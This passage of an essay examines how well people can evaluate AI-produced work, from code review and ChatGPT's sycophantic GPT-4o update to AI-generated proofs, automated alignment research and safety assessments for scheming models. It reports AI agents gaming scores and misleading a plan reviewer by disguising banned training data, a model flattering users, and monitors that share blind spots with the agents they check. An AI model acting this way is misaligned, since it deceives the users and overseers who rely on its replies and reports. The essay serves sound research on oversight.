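The data are therefore evidence against a flood of faults that show up within weeks. They provide little evidence about silent defects like those in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which the supplied tests missed. Measuring those would require drawing a random sample of merged changes from before and after the rise in AI use, and examining each one much more thoroughly than the original reviewer did.

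Causes are also hard to establish. He and colleagues could compare each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their conservative estimate is a 1.5-fold rise, less than the overall doubling, because some of the increase followed a company-wide trend. They had no comparison group for the decline in human review because it happened across the whole company at once.

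Other projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the code's author reviewed about 80% of the changes that had no trace of AI use. For changes with such traces, the share was typically 8 percentage points lower. The difference disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell.

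*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most changes people wrote with AI help closed without explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when the contributor had little ownership of the code than when the contributor was a core member. The opposite was true of changes people wrote without AI help.

Quick approval isn't always careless. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), projects merged changes from all five AI agents faster on average than changes from humans, even though those from four of the agents drew more comments. The agents may have been doing smaller, better-defined tasks, which are quicker to check.

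### How user ratings helped produce a sycophantic update

A chatbot's users do much of the evaluating. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

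OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A made-up example shows how this can happen without any signal getting worse. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training starts to favour flattery.

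OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before the release. The model did well on standard tests of knowledge, coding and conversation. Safety tests focused on malicious users and direct harm. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines for the model discouraged it. A small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it.

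That trial was a poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward, along with preferences between replies and how much people used the product. If users overrate flattery, that error affects both the training and the trial, and adding more users does not remove it.

Expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, did better. Some told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against good test results and satisfied users, and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

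Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, write that the update was one of several candidates and was called HH internally. According to four employees, users in the trial preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH was too eager to continue conversations and praise the user.

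The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In both accounts, people inside the company noticed something that didn't show up in the ratings.

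OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

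People found the fault within a weekend and the company could reverse it, but the update had already gone out to a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Public release may also have exposed what individual ratings hid. Someone who receives a compliment may believe it, but the flattery is obvious once thousands of people compare the compliments they have received. This works for faults that become obvious when people compare their experiences.

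How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees who examined the update afterwards reached a similar conclusion, that training had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Laboratory studies in which people rated sycophantic replies more highly make this explanation plausible, but neither account gives the size of the effect.

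The rollback didn't completely remove the problem either. The restored version, from late March, was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Apparently a product can become much more flattering without provoking the kind of protest that HH did.

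OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over behavioural problems even when user trials look good. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and which some users found cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to goals that included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company with such goals wants its users' approval for its own sake as well as honest replies, which makes it harder to say what it intends.

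Ratings of other chatbots show a similar preference, even without a bad release. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. The most common severe problem was a serious risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

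In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. The risky behaviour may not have caused the higher ratings, because people who seek this kind of help may differ from other users. The tool also rated only the potential for harm, since a single conversation seldom shows what happened next. Severe cases were so rare that they would barely affect an average rating, as with the vulnerable simulated users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

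In some conversations, users came back to say they regretted sending personal messages that the AI had written for them. One wrote, "it wasn't me". Any rating they gave when the message was ready would not have reflected that regret.

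## Research as the disputed case

Optimists and pessimists agree about many of the faults in everyday products. Both expect tests to miss some bugs, users to overrate flattery, and people to discover many of these mistakes later. They disagree about research, especially AI safety research, because the optimists' plan has AI do that work and people evaluate it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argued that the AI wouldn't have to be fully aligned, since people should mistrust its output anyway and discard whatever they can't rigorously evaluate.

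How much would survive that rule depends on the kind of research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, uses Leike's scale from crisp to fuzzy tasks. A *crisp* task has clear criteria on which experts agree, and a *fuzzy* task lacks them. Bowkis and colleagues add that some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can say exactly what makes it one. They worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

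### Proofs

Few kinds of research have a clearer standard of correctness than proving a theorem, and a computer can check the proof. A mathematician writes the theorem and every step of the argument in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. A reader who trusts that program doesn't have to follow the argument.

A proof written in ordinary prose needs an expert to check it. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

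In October 2026 OpenAI released far more proofs than experts could quickly review. It had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version.

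OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on a construction that the error invalidated. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts.

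These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that figure includes only faults that people noticed almost immediately. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told reporters he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He was concerned about the results without a Lean version.

Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). An evaluator who approved only those manuscripts would accept almost no invalid proofs, but would also set aside more than half of the results, most of which are probably sound.

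Producing the Lean version may take people less effort in future, because the model can write it too. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to find its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 more to formalise and verify it. This is the optimists' best case, in which the producer supplies evidence that makes its own work easy to check.

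A formal check doesn't establish that the theorem in Lean is the one the mathematician wanted. If a and b are natural numbers, Lean defines a − b as zero whenever b is larger, so that the answer is also a natural number. Anyone can therefore prove in Lean that a − b is never negative, which is false for ordinary subtraction. The proof is valid under Lean's definitions, so somebody who knows the subject has to read them to catch the difference.

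The Navier–Stokes proof had a related problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that its Lean version doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. So the theorem is probably true, but the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof.

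Designers may also want more than a true theorem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, supplied a Lean certificate for every result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Lean can't detect missing citations or make a proof useful to other mathematicians. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the October paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said he would have rejected it immediately if he had received it as a journal editor.

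### Experiments with a measured target

An experiment can't prove that its conclusion is right, but researchers can agree in advance on how to score it. AI agents already do well when there is such a score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers.

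*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended this to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method, spend about 30 minutes training a small model with it, and submit the model for scoring. The agents shared results and built on one another's code.

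The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed share = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 80% would close half the distance to a perfect score. Each kind of behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the root. A method that closed half the distance on three benchmarks and none on a fourth would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting the easiest benchmark.

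The researchers also kept one benchmark for each behaviour hidden from the agents. The leading method improved on the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases, and selected methods also worked on larger models. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the result didn't carry over. Benchmark scores can therefore also depart from what designers intend, and in this study measuring the same behaviour in several ways narrowed that gap.

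The agents reduced the ten behaviours but didn't eliminate them. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full setup closed 23% and 29% of the distance. The agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which researchers had submitted ideas. That comparison favoured the agents, though, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

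Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), none of which became a method they reported. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve its plan, for example by disguising a banned kind of training data. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both that reviewer and the later check that confirmed the cheating. Agents and monitors may therefore share blind spots, and the 2.4% rate is a minimum.

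Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version reached 65% on an automated audit of all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the small models' results on hidden benchmarks.

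Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are only proxies for a model's behaviour in use, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Someone still has to judge how well these scores reflect that behaviour. People also chose the behaviours and the benchmarks before the agents did the clearly specified part of the research.

### Open-ended papers

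Much research has no agreed score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed in character. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing power for experiments.

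The agents handled the engineering without human help, except for one software bug, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible hypotheses and then dropped them after small, poorly designed tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

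Optimists can take some comfort from this. The graders recognized the bad papers as bad, and rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents also didn't hide their failures, but reported negative results and abandoned claims that would have been more appealing.

But these graders had spent months on the same questions, and grading took so much expert time that Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made their grading harsher. Neither paper was good, so the study can't show whether the graders would have recognised a good one.

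The same limit applies to the AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. Its refusals may reflect good judgment or just a tendency to reject everything. Another, more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

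A few AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review, including one of three that the AI Scientist system submitted to a 2025 workshop. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If reviewers accept 5% of bad papers, someone who submits 20 has about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* tested whether people can stop flawed papers before publication. In it, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete social science studies on four datasets, ranging from modern health surveys to population registers of Qing-dynasty China. In one arm, the AI produced a finished paper by itself. In the other, fixed code did the data processing and statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision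 to publish. Three experts who didn't know which arm a study came from judged the results.

| | AI alone | With fixed code and human approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Question feasible with the data | 37% | 83% |
| Credible case for cause and effect | 31% | 65% |
| Results consistent with the analysis | 29% | 78% |
| Counted as a failure | 72% | 16% |

In one run, the AI proposed comparing rural and urban residents to measure how a rural health-insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. A statistical check showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate the scheme's effect. The AI reviewers understated the problem at first. The person in charge refused to approve the paper.

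Zhu and colleagues count a refusal like this as successful containment, so the 84% of runs that didn't count as failures can include refused papers as well as good ones. In the arm with human approval, 35% of runs lacked a credible case for cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures of any kind. If every approved paper with that flaw counted as a failure, as their definition implies, people must have refused at least 19 of the 100 papers. They would then have approved at most 81, including the 16 failures, so at least about 20% of their approvals would have been wrong.

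The failure rate also doesn't measure whether people rejected too many papers, because someone who rejected every paper would have scored zero. The effect of human approval is hard to separate from that of the fixed code. In a further 80 runs, removing human approval alone raised failures from 20% to 35%, a difference of three runs out of 20. The study does give reasonable evidence that the whole arrangement keeps many bad papers from going out.

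### Safety assessments

A developer who wants to release a more capable model needs to know whether it's safe. Bowkis and colleagues call the answer an overall safety assessment, which in their version estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming, meaning that it isn't strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They imagine each generation of AI helping to assess the next, while people gradually hand over more of the research. They assume that the AIs doing this research don't sabotage it, but argue that it could still produce a convincing assessment that is wrong.

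Nobody can measure directly whether a very capable model would behave well with real power, because letting it try could be catastrophic. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on smaller models that they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone must then judge how far a result from a small model applies to a larger one that may have learned to misbehave differently. Bowkis and colleagues think people often get fuzzy judgements like this wrong. They cite 19th-century physicists, most of whom believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

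Human safety researchers face the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect errors by AI researchers to be harder to spot:

- Training on human approval favours whatever errors reviewers miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for instance, and so reveal to the model what the test is for.
- Copies of one model, or models with similar training, tend to make the same mistakes.
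- A larger volume of research leaves more room for hidden connections between results.
- Some arguments may be beyond what people can follow.

The mathematics release contains mild versions of several of these. One sign error brought down three manuscripts, hundreds of papers arrived at once, and experts couldn't follow some of them. Mathematicians can check proofs in Lean, but no comparable tool can check the claim that an experiment on a small model is relevant to a large one. The size of the effect is much less clear. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how much worse AI research would be than human research, and they grant that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

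Their most distinctive point is that an assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is right. Suppose a developer initially puts the chance that a model is scheming at 50%, then runs ten studies. Each would miss a scheming model half the time, and none raises false alarms. If all ten find nothing and their misses are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

Now suppose all ten studies share an assumption about how models work, and there's a 10% chance that it's wrong, in which case every study would miss the scheming. The same ten results then leave a 9% chance that the model is scheming, and running a hundred more studies of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Even if each study's stated uncertainty were correct, a developer who combined the results as if they were independent would be overconfident by a factor of about 90.

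In most sciences, later experiments expose mistaken conclusions. Physicists gave up the aether after measurements failed to detect it and Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. But a developer who releases a scheming model because of a bad assessment may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

### The evidence from peer review

Leike's best evidence that people can judge research comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper there takes over 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. NeurIPS has tested its reviewing by sending the same papers to two separate committees, and Leike reports that they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. He calls this rate incredibly high, given that writing a paper takes about a hundred times as much effort as reviewing it.

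The committees' 77% agreement rate is less impressive given that they reject most papers. Kirgis and colleagues report from the same experiments that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. If the committees disagreed on 23% of papers, and each rejected half of the papers the other accepted, then each must have accepted about 23%. Two committees that accepted 23% of papers at random would agree about 65% of the time.

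| Out of 100 papers | Random committees | Actual committees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept | 5 | 11.5 |
| Only one accepts | 35 | 23 |
| Both reject | 59 | 65.5 |
| Agreement | 65% | 77% |

Agreement between the real committees was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Someone who rejected every paper unread would also agree with a real committee 77% of the time. The reviews do contain information, since both committees accepted the same paper about twice as often as chance would predict. Leike's modest claim that reviewers agree more than they would by chance therefore holds up.

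He also reports 94% agreement on accepting the papers rated highest, those chosen for talks or special mention. If this means that a second committee accepted 94% of the first one's top papers, the best work is much easier to recognise than the rest. If it instead measures agreement across all papers on whether each deserves the top rating, it is weak evidence, because two committees that each gave that rating to a random 3% of papers would also agree 94% of the time.

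Agreement between two committees doesn't show that either is correct. Two committees that both favour polished writing will agree about a polished paper with a false conclusion, much as the students who judged programs agreed with each other more than with the tests. NeurIPS doesn't ask its reviewers to verify every line. Leike calls research notoriously difficult to evaluate, and limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. The evaluators' approval defines success at that task, so the evidence can't show how closely approval tracks the truth.

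When an AI does the writing, reviewing the work can take longer than producing it. OpenAI's mathematical results each took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, on average. Reviewing all 722 manuscripts for 12 hours each would take about 8,700 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. Checking the mathematics would still be far easier than doing it oneself.

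### Replies and remedies

Leike anticipated part of the pessimists' argument. He wrote that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks avoiding AI would solve the difficulty, but it doesn't answer the claim that using AI for research would make undetected errors more common.

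His rule of discarding what people can't rigorously evaluate is more helpful. A developer who applied it to safety assessments wouldn't release a model on an unclear case. But like Christiano's advice to send unclear work back, the rule can't stop an error that nobody notices.

Chen and colleagues discuss the paper by Bowkis and colleagues and mostly agree with it. They present their own work as comparatively safe to automate because they judge fixes by benchmarks chosen in advance rather than by open-ended human judgement. They add that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Their paper's title accordingly limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, though the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, omits this limit.

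People who use AI agents for research every day are similarly cautious. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) describe letting agents work on mathematics and machine learning on their own, in one session for over 20 hours. They call verification only partially solved and say a researcher must still review the work rigorously to reach a high degree of certainty.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. One is to train AI researchers on tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that they can't. Since nobody can grade those tasks directly, developers would need to understand generalisation well enough to predict whether the skill will carry over. Bowkis and colleagues cite Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* for this approach. An AI that learned to predict the results of existing honesty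 tests, for example, might not be able to design a better test if the existing ones don't measure honesty.

The other is to improve the human verdict, for instance by splitting a large question into smaller ones or by having AI systems debate it. Some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, so splitting helps only if people judge them better than the original question. Current methods also lack a good way to combine answers whose errors are connected, as in the example of the ten studies.

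Both ideas need tests on fuzzy research with a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that only experts can judge, and finished projects whose results the model hasn't seen. They also propose having one team prompt an AI to hide errors in research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would give a false approval rate for this kind of work, at least for errors the first team knows how to plant.
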